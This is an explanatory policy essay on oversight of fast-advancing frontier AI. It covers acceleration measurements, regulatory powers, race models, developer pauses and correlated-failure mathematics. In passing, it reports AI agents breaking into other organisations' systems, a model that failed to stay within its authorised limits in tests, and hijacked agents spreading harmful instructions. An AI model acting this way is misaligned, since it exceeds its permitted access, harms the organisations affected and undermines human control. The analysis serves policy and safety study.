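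Others extrapolate less steeply. thezvi quotes Benjamin Todd's projection from Anthropic's internal data, in which the company's model Claude leads its research by mid-2027 and research is plausibly close to full automation by the end of that year. thezvi puts the current pace several months ahead of the scenario *AI 2027*, although its writers had found that measurable progress in 2025 was slower than the scenario described. The METR team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Forecasters who missed this acceleration could also miss the next change, whether it is a speed-up or a slowdown.

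### Reasons to expect a slower pace

The essay *METR Time Horizons* finds that time horizons have been growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, and expects a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. The slowdown would come from limits on scaling up reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. Developers could increase it very quickly while it used little of their compute. Once it uses a large share, it can grow only about as fast as their total compute.

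METR's findings are some evidence against a slowdown. It found no evidence that methods, compute or data would block further progress over the next 12 months. But METR was not confident in this conclusion, its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis, so it is still reasonable to expect a slowdown.

It might not slow progress much, though. The essay still gives a median of three years to artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that matches people at most mental work. OpenAI aims to have a model that can carry out AI research by March 2028 and claims strong progress, according to The Indian Express. That date is later than Cotra's naive extrapolation but earlier than most legislatures would normally pass and apply a complicated law.

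All this evidence concerns capability. It doesn't show that hospitals, banks or electricity companies are adopting AI twice as fast. Slower deployment could leave time to act before the new systems become part of essential services.

### Seeing and testing

METR performed only one of the five functions of oversight at Anthropic, which was to see what the company was building, and it did so by invitation. Cotra reports that Anthropic also told investors, in the registration document it filed before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its own safety policy for dramatic acceleration caused by AI.

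The policy sets two conditions. Progress must be running, or expected to run, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI must plausibly be the cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met both. That is a fair reading of METR's central judgement, but the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 extends both below and above the twofold threshold, and METR's baseline period may have been slower than the fastest earlier rate. Anthropic decides which reading to adopt. In November, McCandlish promised to publish the company's own analysis of where it stands.

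American states have begun to require some disclosure. California's frontier AI law, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and to give the state summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These summaries are relevant to the models METR studied, but because developers write them, they give the state much less information than METR had. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois also has a frontier AI law.

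The European Commission has stronger powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, so it can demand documents from a developer and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. It has put questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither company can treat those questions as Anthropic treated METR's requests, because the Commission can fine a developer that supplies misleading information or refuses access.

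Under rules from 2023, companies in China that offer the public generative AI services able to influence opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. The rules exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the Chinese public, so an internal model that speeds up research could fall outside them. Chinese officials may have other ways to look inside a company, but a state competing in an AI race, as in the Take-Off scenario, is not impartial when it inspects companies.

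US federal officials have also prepared a framework for testing frontier models but have not published it, so outsiders cannot judge how good the tests are or know what happens after a model fails. People dispute whether the framework is voluntary in practice. A company may find it hard to refuse a government that is also its customer and controls its export licences.

The White House's main public instrument is an accord that leading companies signed in September. It has no legal force. On 3 December, according to the broadcaster CNA, members of the administration's AI task force met representatives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, and they set dates:

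- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. It will also announce a process for internal controls, including controls to keep models from entering digital systems in unexpected ways.
- By 31 January 2027, each company will have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim to" have an independent committee of its board meet to review its compliance.

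The external auditor is the only part of this that could count as oversight, and its independence is limited if the developer chooses it, pays it and can end the contract. METR does not take payment for its work, but it still had to give Anthropic control over what it published. The dates are still useful, because by February anybody can ask each company to name its auditor, and it would be informative if a company didn't answer.

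Anthropic has separately committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. McCandlish argues that greater access gives reviewers a clearer picture, and the METR assessment supports this. The assessment also shows how much a developer can learn about its own speed before anyone else knows.

### Stopping a system

The European Commission can order a developer to restrict a general-purpose model, withdraw it or recall it from the EU market. This power applies to released products, and it would not necessarily stop a company from training a model in California or using it there to build the next one. Much of the current acceleration seems to come from such internal use.

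State laws in force in the United States rely on disclosure, reporting and fines. Neither they nor any federal statute gives an official a general power to halt a training run. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has called for government authority to halt the deployment of AI models that carry catastrophic risk. The president could perhaps use emergency or national security powers, but would have to improvise under pressure, with no settled test for when to act.

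The United States government has a clearer legal means of slowing developers in China than of stopping domestic ones, because it controls exports of advanced chips. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to address a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in data centres abroad. Enforcement has been uneven. Lau and colleagues describe licensing records showing that the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May, although none had shipped by then and Nvidia has since halted shipments of the model involved.

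That leaves the companies to decide whether to slow down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to slow the pace of improvement, while METR's researchers were still working at his company. Several rivals supported him, but President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang did not. Developers may have reasons to keep accelerating even while they ask for a slowdown, and a voluntary slowdown works only if they don't act on those reasons.

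### Incidents and compensation

After several incidents in 2026 in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems, incident reporting has received more attention than any other function. California requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to its Office of Emergency Services within 15 days or, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, to an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York will require reports within 72 hours. Developers of the most capable models in the EU must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office.

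Officials can learn from these reports what has happened, but they would still need a team that can contain a failure spreading at several companies at once. A cross-party group of more than two dozen members of the House of Representatives has set up an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to act as a rapid-response body. Its members would use their contacts in industry, government and intelligence to find out why a system malfunctioned and inform Congress. The caucus has no power to take a system offline or compel a company to hand over its logs, so it would depend on voluntary cooperation.

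Compensation still depends largely on ordinary courts. The EU has updated its law on defective products to cover software, including AI, for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Someone injured by a defective system can claim without proving that the manufacturer was careless. But the law covers only death, injury, damaged property and lost data, not purely financial loss, which may make up most systemic harm. If an AI failure stopped a payment network for a week, a shopkeeper who lost sales would need some other legal ground for a claim.

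### Bills for the next Congress

American law could change in 2027. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and their incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies. Subpoenas would let them get more information without a new law. thezvi endorses a suggestion that Congress subpoena the full version of METR's report.

Three federal proposals are relevant, and none of them is law:

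- The FRONTIER Act is a House bill that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting. The new version would override state AI laws only where they are less strict, expand the reporting of safety incidents, and require disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement. Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes when Lau and colleagues described them at the start of December.
- SAFE AI exists as an outline from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, two Democrats and a Republican. Most of its measures would start after 18 months.
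- MONITOR is a third proposal for federal oversight.

The election made such laws more likely but not certain. Democrats will have 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, and neither majority is large enough to override a presidential veto. Some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special panel on AI because it would take work from their committees. States may act first. Democrats gained full control of six more state governments, and many of their candidates had campaigned on data centres and digital surveillance.

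### What a delay of 18 months amounts to

A law that starts in 18 months will meet different AI systems from those its drafters knew. The time horizon gives a rough idea of the difference. If the horizon doubles at a steady rate, the growth during a delay is:

growth = 2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, puts the doubling time at roughly four months, compared with METR's older estimate of seven. Over SAFE AI's 18-month delay, a four-month doubling time gives growth of about 23 times (2^(18/4)), and a seven-month doubling time gives about 6 times (2^(18/7)).

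| Delay | Growth if the horizon doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 8 times | 3 times |
| 18 months | 23 times | 6 times |
| 24 months | 64 times | 11 times |

The last row is perhaps more realistic because it allows six months for Congress to pass the bill, and the 18 months would begin only after that.

If the 12-hour horizon of February 2026 grew 23-fold, it would reach about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. If it grew sixfold, it would reach about 70 hours, or less than two working weeks. An inspector who had prepared to examine an assistant for day-long tasks would face a system that could run a small project.

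A 23-fold increase in the length of tasks AI systems can handle does not make them 23 times as dangerous. A small increase could be decisive if it let a model do a particular harmful task for the first time, while a large one might change little if the model still failed half the time at work that must be done correctly. Task length also doesn't measure how many people use AI, what they let it control or how well they defend themselves. In the British scenarios, Slow Burn and Open Frontier have the same level of AI capability but differ in these factors.

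The doubling time may not hold either. The figures would be lower if growth slows, as some forecasters expect, and higher if automation compounds. METR's 1.9 comes from a different index, so it can't be multiplied in directly. Measurement is also becoming harder. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, near the upper limit of what METR's tasks can measure.

Not all of this growth is due to the delay, since capability would probably have kept growing even if the law had taken effect at once. Companies also often prepare for a law before it binds them, and a delay gives an agency time to hire staff and write workable rules. The calculation shows only how far the systems may advance while officials prepare, and so why a rule tied to the abilities of one year's models could be out of date by the time it takes effect.

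### Collingridge's dilemma

Lawmakers could avoid the delay by acting earlier, but then they would know less. The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, society can change it fairly cheaply, but nobody can foresee its harms well enough to know what to change. By the time the harms are clear, people have built businesses, habits and other technologies around it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

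Before any hospital uses AI for admissions, a ministry can require a manual backup at little cost, but it has no failures to cite as evidence that the backup is worth having. Ten years later it may have that evidence, but by then hundreds of hospitals may no longer employ anyone who remembers how to admit patients by hand.

Frontier AI makes the dilemma harder in two ways. Fast scaling shortens the time between the first warning and widespread dependence. An open-weight model can also become nearly impossible to control on the day it is released, before anyone depends on it.

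Collingridge was concerned with facts that nobody could yet know, but developers already have some of the information that regulators lack in 2026, such as test scores for unreleased models and the speed of their own research. This also makes the dilemma less severe than it looks, because a legal right to that information would help regulators make a better decision without waiting for harm.

Collingridge recommended that officials make decisions people could correct later at reasonable cost, rather than wait for certainty or ban whatever they couldn't predict. For frontier AI, his advice favours measures such as reporting duties, rights of inspection and manual backups, which a government can drop if they prove unnecessary. It also counts against letting a payment system depend on a single model before anyone has worked out how to replace it.

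## Why would developers move faster than they think is safe?

A developer can believe the whole industry is moving too fast and still speed up, because a company that slows down alone may lose its place to a less careful rival. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players would both do better by cooperating, but each gains by refusing to, whatever the other does.

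Mathematical models of races show how much competition could reduce safety and what might ease the pressure to rush, if their assumptions hold. In 2026 the leading developers behaved partly as these models predict, but they stopped some work that a simple race would have pushed them to continue.

### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Their model has four quantities:

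- The number of teams is *n*.
- Each team's capability, *c*, is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. A large spread μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners.
- Each team chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- Enmity, *e*, is how much a team minds another team winning. At 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

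Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability *c* minus its safety level *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity toward the rival.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. This is plausible because a laboratory can know its budget and staff well but have little idea how hard the remaining problems are. All the teams are in the same position, so they choose the same safety level, and each of the *n* teams wins with probability 1/*n*. That level is stable (a Nash equilibrium) if no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

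To find that level, suppose one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε:

1. Its score rises by ε, which raises its chance of winning by ε/μ.
2. Winning in a rival's place is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*) = *se*, so the expected gain is ε*se*/μ.
3. The team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster. The expected loss is ε/*n*.

The gain equals the loss when *se*/μ = 1/*n*, which gives

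*s* = μ / (*n* × *e*)

At any safety level above the result, a team gains by cutting safety, so the teams keep cutting until they reach that level. If the result is above 1, the teams choose complete safety.

With a spread of 1, two fully hostile teams (*e* = 1) choose a safety level of 0.5, so the race ends in disaster half the time. Five fully hostile teams choose 0.2, which raises the chance of disaster to 80%. Two half-hostile teams (*e* = 0.5) choose a safety level of 1 and avoid disaster.

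The two fully hostile teams in the model understand the danger, and both would prefer to be careful. At a safety level of 0.5, each has a one-in-four chance of building a successful AI, compared with one in two if both chose complete safety. But if one team chose complete safety, the other would gain by choosing less.

Enmity between developers can come from distrust as well as dislike. A company that expects its rivals to build AI recklessly has a strong reason to beat them, so worrying about safety can make a race worse.

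### Why more information can raise the danger

Teams might be expected to take more care when they know where they stand. In this model they usually take less. The formulas from Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster when the spread is 1:

| | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two fully hostile teams | 50% | 67% | 67% |
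| Five fully hostile teams | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two half-hostile teams | 0% | 56% | 42% |

When two fully hostile teams each know only their own capability, each sets its safety at half that capability. The strongest possible team therefore chooses a safety level of 0.5, the same as it would if it didn't know its capability. Every weaker team chooses less safety to make up for its lower capability.

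When every team's capability is public, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by *e*. If it took more precautions, the second team would find it worthwhile to cut corners and overtake it. A leader that is 0.1 ahead of a fully hostile rival therefore chooses a safety level of only 0.1. The average lead between two such teams is one third, so the average safety level is also one third and the chance of disaster is 67%.

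This complicates the case for transparency. If officials published exactly how fast each developer was progressing, they could make a close race more dangerous. They could avoid this by inspecting companies confidentially. The model also concerns only what teams know about capability. Reliable information about a rival's precautions could make the race safer, because a developer that knows its rival is being careful has less reason to skip its own precautions.

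### When safety research and regulation fail to help

Safer technology can tempt people to take more risk. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe model this effect among countries racing to deploy a risky technology. They find that if competitors are not yet using the riskiest version, making the technology safer may reduce the danger by less than expected, or even increase it.

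Suppose a country can deploy a modest system with a 5% chance of disaster or a powerful one with a 30% chance, and it chooses the modest one. Researchers then halve the risk of the powerful system to 15%. If the country now considers that risk acceptable and switches, its chance of disaster triples from 5% to 15%. If it had already been using the powerful system, the same research would have halved its chance of disaster.

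Stafford and his co-authors also disagree with Armstrong and colleagues about close races. In *Racing to the precipice*, a close rival forces the leader to cut corners when capabilities are public. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the danger can fall when a hostile and fairly capable country catches up, because that country no longer has to gamble on a technology it doesn't understand. So keeping a rival slightly behind could make the race safer or more dangerous, depending on which account is closer to the truth.

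Regulation can also fail to help. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models developers who either take every precaution or skip them all and work *v* times as fast. A developer who skips precautions loses its gains to an accident or other setback with probability *p*. Over time, developers copy whichever approach earns more.

In a short race, where the final prize is worth far more than any income along the way, two thresholds matter:

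- Developers as a group do better by being careful if *p* > 1 − 1/*v*. Two careless developers share the prize *v* times as fast as two careful ones, but keep their gains only with probability 1 − *p*. Care is better when (1 − *p*)*v* is less than 1.
- Developers tend to become careful of their own accord only if *p* > 1 − 1/(3*v*). A careless developer wins the whole prize against a careful rival and half of it against a careless one. A careful developer wins half and nothing. Carelessness therefore brings three times as much before allowing for speed and setbacks, and care wins out only when 3(1 − *p*)*v* is less than 1.

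If careless work is 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Between them, developers cut corners even though they would all do better if nobody did, so a rule requiring precautions helps. Above 0.78, they are careful anyway and the rule has no effect. Below 0.33, the rule may do harm, because developers give up the benefits of speed to avoid a fairly small risk.

The range depends on how much precautions slow developers down. If careless work is only 1.1 times as fast as careful work, the same formulas give thresholds of 0.09 and 0.70. Quicker safety checks would therefore make regulation worthwhile at much lower risk. More competitors also widen the range in which regulation helps, because a larger group is more likely to include someone careless who wins.

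In a long race, income along the way matters more to developers than the distant prize, and they are more often careful without a rule requiring it. Han and colleagues find that close monitoring can do harm in such a race by discouraging risks that would have turned out well.

These conclusions are based only on the average payoff to the developers in the race. Han and colleagues also modelled racers sharing the loss from a setback, and the thresholds for a short race did not change. But neither version includes harm to those outside the race, such as hospitals and shopkeepers. Systemic harm would fall largely on them, so rules could benefit society at risks below 0.33. A regulator would also struggle to apply the thresholds, because nobody knows *p* for a frontier model.

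### What the race models assume

All three models assume that precautions reduce speed or performance and that winning brings a large advantage. Armstrong and colleagues make the strongest assumption about winning, that a team ahead by any margin wins the whole race. In 2026 several companies sell frontier models, so coming second can still be profitable. That should make developers less averse to a rival winning, unless they believe that a later system will give its owner a decisive advantage.

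*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model also treats a disaster as equally bad for every team. A company would have more reason to be careful if it suffered most from its own accidents.

Researchers disagree about whether the prospect of a worse disaster would restrain developers. Armstrong and colleagues argue that it should, because losing to a rival looks less bad by comparison, which lowers *e*. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that if coming second is worth little enough, players deploy their systems as though the risk didn't exist, however large the catastrophe. This would make sense for a developer that expected somebody else to take the same risk anyway, since holding back wouldn't protect it.

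*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that racing is in a racer's own interest. It argues that people may overestimate the benefits of winning, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. A government that announces a race may therefore provoke the hostility it feared. The simplest models can't represent this effect because they treat enmity between competitors as fixed.

### Anthropic's changed pledge

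Anthropic had promised to stop training a model that reached certain capability levels unless it could be sure the model was safe. It dropped this promise in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive said it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

In the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The company adds that this situation had not yet arisen. It therefore changed its policy because it expected such a race.

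Anthropic still promises to delay development in two cases. If it had clear evidence that it was ahead and that no competitor would soon have a similarly capable model, it would wait until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. If it had strong evidence that all its relevant competitors could make such an argument, it would wait until its own precautions were at least as good.

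Neither promise applies when a close rival has weak precautions, which is when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, but that leaves the decision to the company. Anthropic also accepts that it will often lack the information to tell which case it is in.

thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no laboratory's safety promises were worth anything. The research organisation GovAI also had a rather negative first reaction, but its *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that Anthropic did not weaken any safeguards already in place. The new policy did, however, remove a promise designed for a time when keeping it would be hard.

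### Calls to slow down

In July, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The letter states that society may need "the option to buy time" to deal with new risks and strengthen oversight (Reece, 2026). The signatories also acknowledged, Axios reports, that competition prevents any laboratory from slowing down alone. They signed as individuals, so the letter did not bind their employers.

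In September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, made a similar case as head of Anthropic. He wanted developers to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators lasting access to its systems, similar to an employee's.
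2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic promised to take the first step, which it could do alone, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. The steps that would slow development depend on other people. Meanwhile, METR found that Anthropic's own research was speeding up. The race models predict this behavior from a company that wants everyone to slow down but won't do so alone.

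Other explanations would also fit. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a company can profit from sounding responsible while it carries on as before. Its leaders may also think that the benefits of AI justify moving quickly. A developer's support for a binding rule that also applies to its rivals would be better evidence that it is trapped in a race, because a company using the race as an excuse would have reason to resist such a rule.

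Amodei does fairly well on this test. In a January essay that Lockwood quotes, he called legislation the only solution to the commercial race. On 30 November, he set out principles for AI laws in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). But supporting a law in general is easier than accepting one that imposes a long delay.

Dario Amodei rejects a complete pause. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, discusses his reasons in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). Amodei believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology will bring great benefits, and that people can build it safely. Only the first reason depends on a race, so even with no competitors he might still move faster than some critics consider safe.

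Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. If the talks failed, he would resume as slowly as the United States could without losing its lead. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead would last. The two men disagree partly about how hard it is to make AI safe. American companies might be able to slow down among themselves if a year or two is enough, but they would need China to slow down too if it takes a decade.

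President Trump refused to support a slowdown. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the blogger Alberto quotes him: "whoever wins AI wins". A government with this view behaves much like a fully hostile team in the model. China's *Global Times*, which Alberto also quotes, dismissed Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Such statements are partly political bargaining, but they give developers in both countries a reason to expect the race to continue.

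### Pauses, a shelved release and other restraints

The simplest version of the race argument predicts that no leading company will stop on its own. In 2026 two of them did, after their agents had broken into other organisations' systems:

- OpenAI paused some training of its latest models in August. The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* puts the pause at just over two weeks, before the limited release of GPT-6 Astra. The company also put its largest planned training run on hold while it prepared new safeguards.
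- Anthropic reported on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.
- In late September OpenAI announced a broader pause in training and in other work that let its most capable models use tools. The Associated Press reported that it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.
- OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra that it had planned for October. According to Reuters, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

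These decisions probably cost the companies money, and OpenAI gave up a release while competing closely with Anthropic. The decisions are good evidence that developers will accept some delay when they can see a specific danger.

The pauses are weaker evidence that developers will slow down by as much as Amodei wants. If the time horizon doubles every four months, delaying all development by two weeks would leave it about 8% shorter than it would have been without the delay, while a one-year delay would leave it at an eighth of what it would have been. The pauses also followed incidents that embarrassed the companies, and a developer may not get such a warning before a more serious failure.

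Shelving a release may not slow research, because the company can keep using the model internally. Elon Musk said in September that research was unlikely to slow down but that companies could keep new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

Liability gives companies another reason to be careful. *Racing to the precipice* leaves it out, but the same method can include it. Suppose each team expects to pay a penalty *P* if it causes a disaster, measured as a share of what success would be worth to it. With fully hostile teams, a spread of 1 and no information about capability, the safety level is *s* = 1/*n* + *P*/(1 + *P*), again with a maximum of 1. With two teams, a penalty worth half as much as success raises the safety level from 0.5 to 0.83 and cuts the chance of disaster from 50% to 17%.

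If a company thinks it has only a one-in-ten chance of having to pay a penalty, the penalty will carry roughly a tenth of the weight in its decisions. A company also can't pay out more than it owns, however much damage it does, so liability is likely to work better for ordinary accidents than for the collapse of a payment system.

Customers and reputation can restrain companies before a court is involved. A bank has good reason to leave a supplier whose agents ignore instructions, and the supplier knows this. But customers can punish only what they find out about, and they know little about models that a company uses internally.

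In the model from Han and colleagues, a careless developer that gets caught loses its income for that stage of the race. This discourages carelessness in a long race, where income is most of what the developer stands to gain, but matters much less in a short race, where the final prize is much larger than that income. This suggests that customers will have less influence over a company that believes it is close to automating AI research and expects a decisive lead from doing so.

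## What turns a local AI failure into a systemic one?

An AI failure becomes systemic when it reaches many organisations before anyone can stop it, and a service that society needs breaks down before those organisations can recover. Most failures do not become systemic. For example, if a developer cuts corners and its model gives one clinic's patients the wrong appointment times, other clinics carry on as normal.

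For a failure to go further, five conditions generally have to hold:

1. The AI system can do serious damage. This may come from skill, such as finding flaws in software, or from access, such as control over payments. Outside testing can reveal the danger, and an official with the power to stop the system can keep it off the market.
2. Many organisations are exposed to it. Officials can limit this only if they can see which essential services depend on which models.
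3. The failure has a way to spread, either through a supplier that the organisations share or from one organisation to the next. Testers can look for weak connections, and officials can order firms to cut them.
4. Containment comes too late. The power to stop a system helps here, but only if incident responders notice the failure in time.
5. Recovery is slow or impossible. Incident response matters most here, including backups that staff have practised using.

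Liability acts on all five indirectly, by giving firms a reason to prevent losses they would otherwise pass on to other people.

This list combines ideas from accident research, network models and the G20's financial guidance. It is not an established test, and someone else could reasonably divide the problem differently. The five conditions also affect one another. For example, a failure that spreads quickly is more likely to get past attempts to contain it. Multiplying the conditions' probabilities as if they were independent would therefore give a misleading answer.

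Exposure to AI failures varies widely between countries. Bengio and colleagues report that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, while the share is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. The same faulty model could therefore cause a systemic failure in one country and a local one in another.

### One hundred institutions and one model

Suppose 100 hospitals each use a different AI system, and each system has a 1% chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that exactly *k* hospitals fail is

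P(*k*) = C(100, *k*) × 0.01^*k* × 0.99^(100 − *k*)

where C(100, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* hospitals from 100. Adding up the results for *k* = 10 and above gives about 8 chances in 100 million that ten or more fail in the same year.

If all 100 hospitals instead use one model with a 1% chance of failing in a year, they all fail together in 1% of years. The average is still one failure a year, but the chance that ten or more hospitals fail in the same year is about 130,000 times as high as it would be if they failed independently. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which many systems fail together because they share a component, supplier or flaw.

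The average doesn't show this difference, and experience may not either. With independent systems, at least one hospital fails in 63% of years, so managers get regular practice at coping. With the shared model, there is a 90% chance of no failures in ten years, and a regulator could easily take that clean record as evidence that the shared model is safer.

A hundred failures at once are usually worse than a hundred spread over a century. When one hospital loses its computers, ambulances can go to another, but they can't if every hospital loses its computers at the same time.

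There is still a good argument for sharing, since one widely used model may get more testing and better maintenance than 100 small ones. If this cut its yearly chance of failure to 0.1%, the average number of failures would fall tenfold. But all the hospitals would still fail together once in a thousand years on average, far more often than ten independent systems would fail in the same year.

Splitting the hospitals between two suppliers protects them less if the suppliers' models share weaknesses. Suppose each model serves 50 hospitals and fails in 1% of years. If the two fail independently, both fail in the same year only 0.01% of the time. But if one model fails in 30% of the years when the other does, both fail, affecting all 100 hospitals, in 0.3% of years, which is 30 times as often.

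### Do different AI models make different mistakes?

Researchers call reliance on the same model "algorithmic monoculture". *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan with formalising the idea in 2021. They showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each organisation yet leave society worse off than varied, less accurate judgements would. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) explains that when institutions use the same model, its errors become perfectly correlated across them.

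Models from different companies also share many errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of more than 350 models. They looked at multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong, and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer:

| Set of answers | Models | Same wrong answer, on average | Expected from random guessing |
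|---|---|---|---|
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company, or with the same basic design, shared more errors. Pairs of more accurate models also made more similar errors, even after accounting for shared companies and designs. On Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had publicly stated any direct connection between them.

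Some of this agreement may come from test questions whose official answer is wrong. Good models will agree on the right answer to these questions, and the researchers will count it as a shared error. This could make accurate models look more alike than they are. The results also show only that models give the same wrong answers, not that they stop working on the same day.

Tests of AI-written software avoid part of this problem, because researchers run the programs and see where they fail. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes two such experiments. In one, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus had coding agents write 48 versions of the same program using 23 models, and found substantial common-mode failure, in which several versions fail together. In the other, Nogueira and colleagues gave 224 problems to 12 models. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than chance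 would predict. Majority voting among five programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently.

Shared errors can also weaken supervision. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, a model that graded others tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. A hospital that uses one AI system to check another might therefore miss the errors that both systems make.

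Shared judgements can shut people out as well. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants, as ranked by a randomly chosen model. About 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with the 0.3% (0.75^20) expected if the rankings had been independent. Part of this gap is fair, since any sensible ranking should put unsuitable applicants near the bottom.

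*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) argues that a useful audit of this kind of dependence has to compare how the models behave and check whether the similarities predict the failure that matters. A regulator can't measure the dependence by counting suppliers. To run the audit, an inspector would need access to all the models, including those of competing companies.

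### How a failure spreads from one system to the next

A shared supplier can pass a fault to all its customers at once. Other failures spread step by step, for example when a hijacked agent sends harmful instructions to the agents it works with. A branching model, like those epidemiologists use for infections, shows when such a failure dies out.

Let *R* be the average number of further systems that each affected system disrupts:

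*R* = links per affected system × chance of transmission along each link

If *R* is below 1, each round is smaller on average than the one before. Starting from one failure, the expected total is

1 + *R* + *R*² + *R*³ + … = 1/(1 − *R*)

With 20 links and a 4% chance of transmission, *R* is 0.8 and the expected total is 5 failed systems, including the first. If the chance of transmission doubles to 8%, *R* rises to 1.6. Each round is then larger on average than the one before, and the failure can spread through the whole network. After ten rounds, the expected total is about 290. About a third of failures still die out early by luck, so a few small incidents wouldn't prove that the network is safe.

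Doubling the number of links has the same effect on *R*. If organisations connect each system to 40 others instead of 20, *R* reaches 1.6 with the original 4% chance of transmission. Faster deployment could therefore push a network past the threshold even if no model becomes more capable or less reliable.

Early detection lowers *R* by allowing affected systems to be isolated before they affect others. If *R* is 1.6, isolating 30% of them lowers it only to 1.12, so the failure can still spread widely. Isolating half lowers it to 0.8, and the expected total is 5 again. *R* reaches the threshold of 1 when 37.5% are isolated. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore matter a great deal when *R* is near 1 but very little when it is far above 1.

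The model leaves out several things that matter in practice:

- Real networks are finite and their links overlap, so a failure eventually reaches systems it has already disrupted. The model can overstate the spread for this reason.
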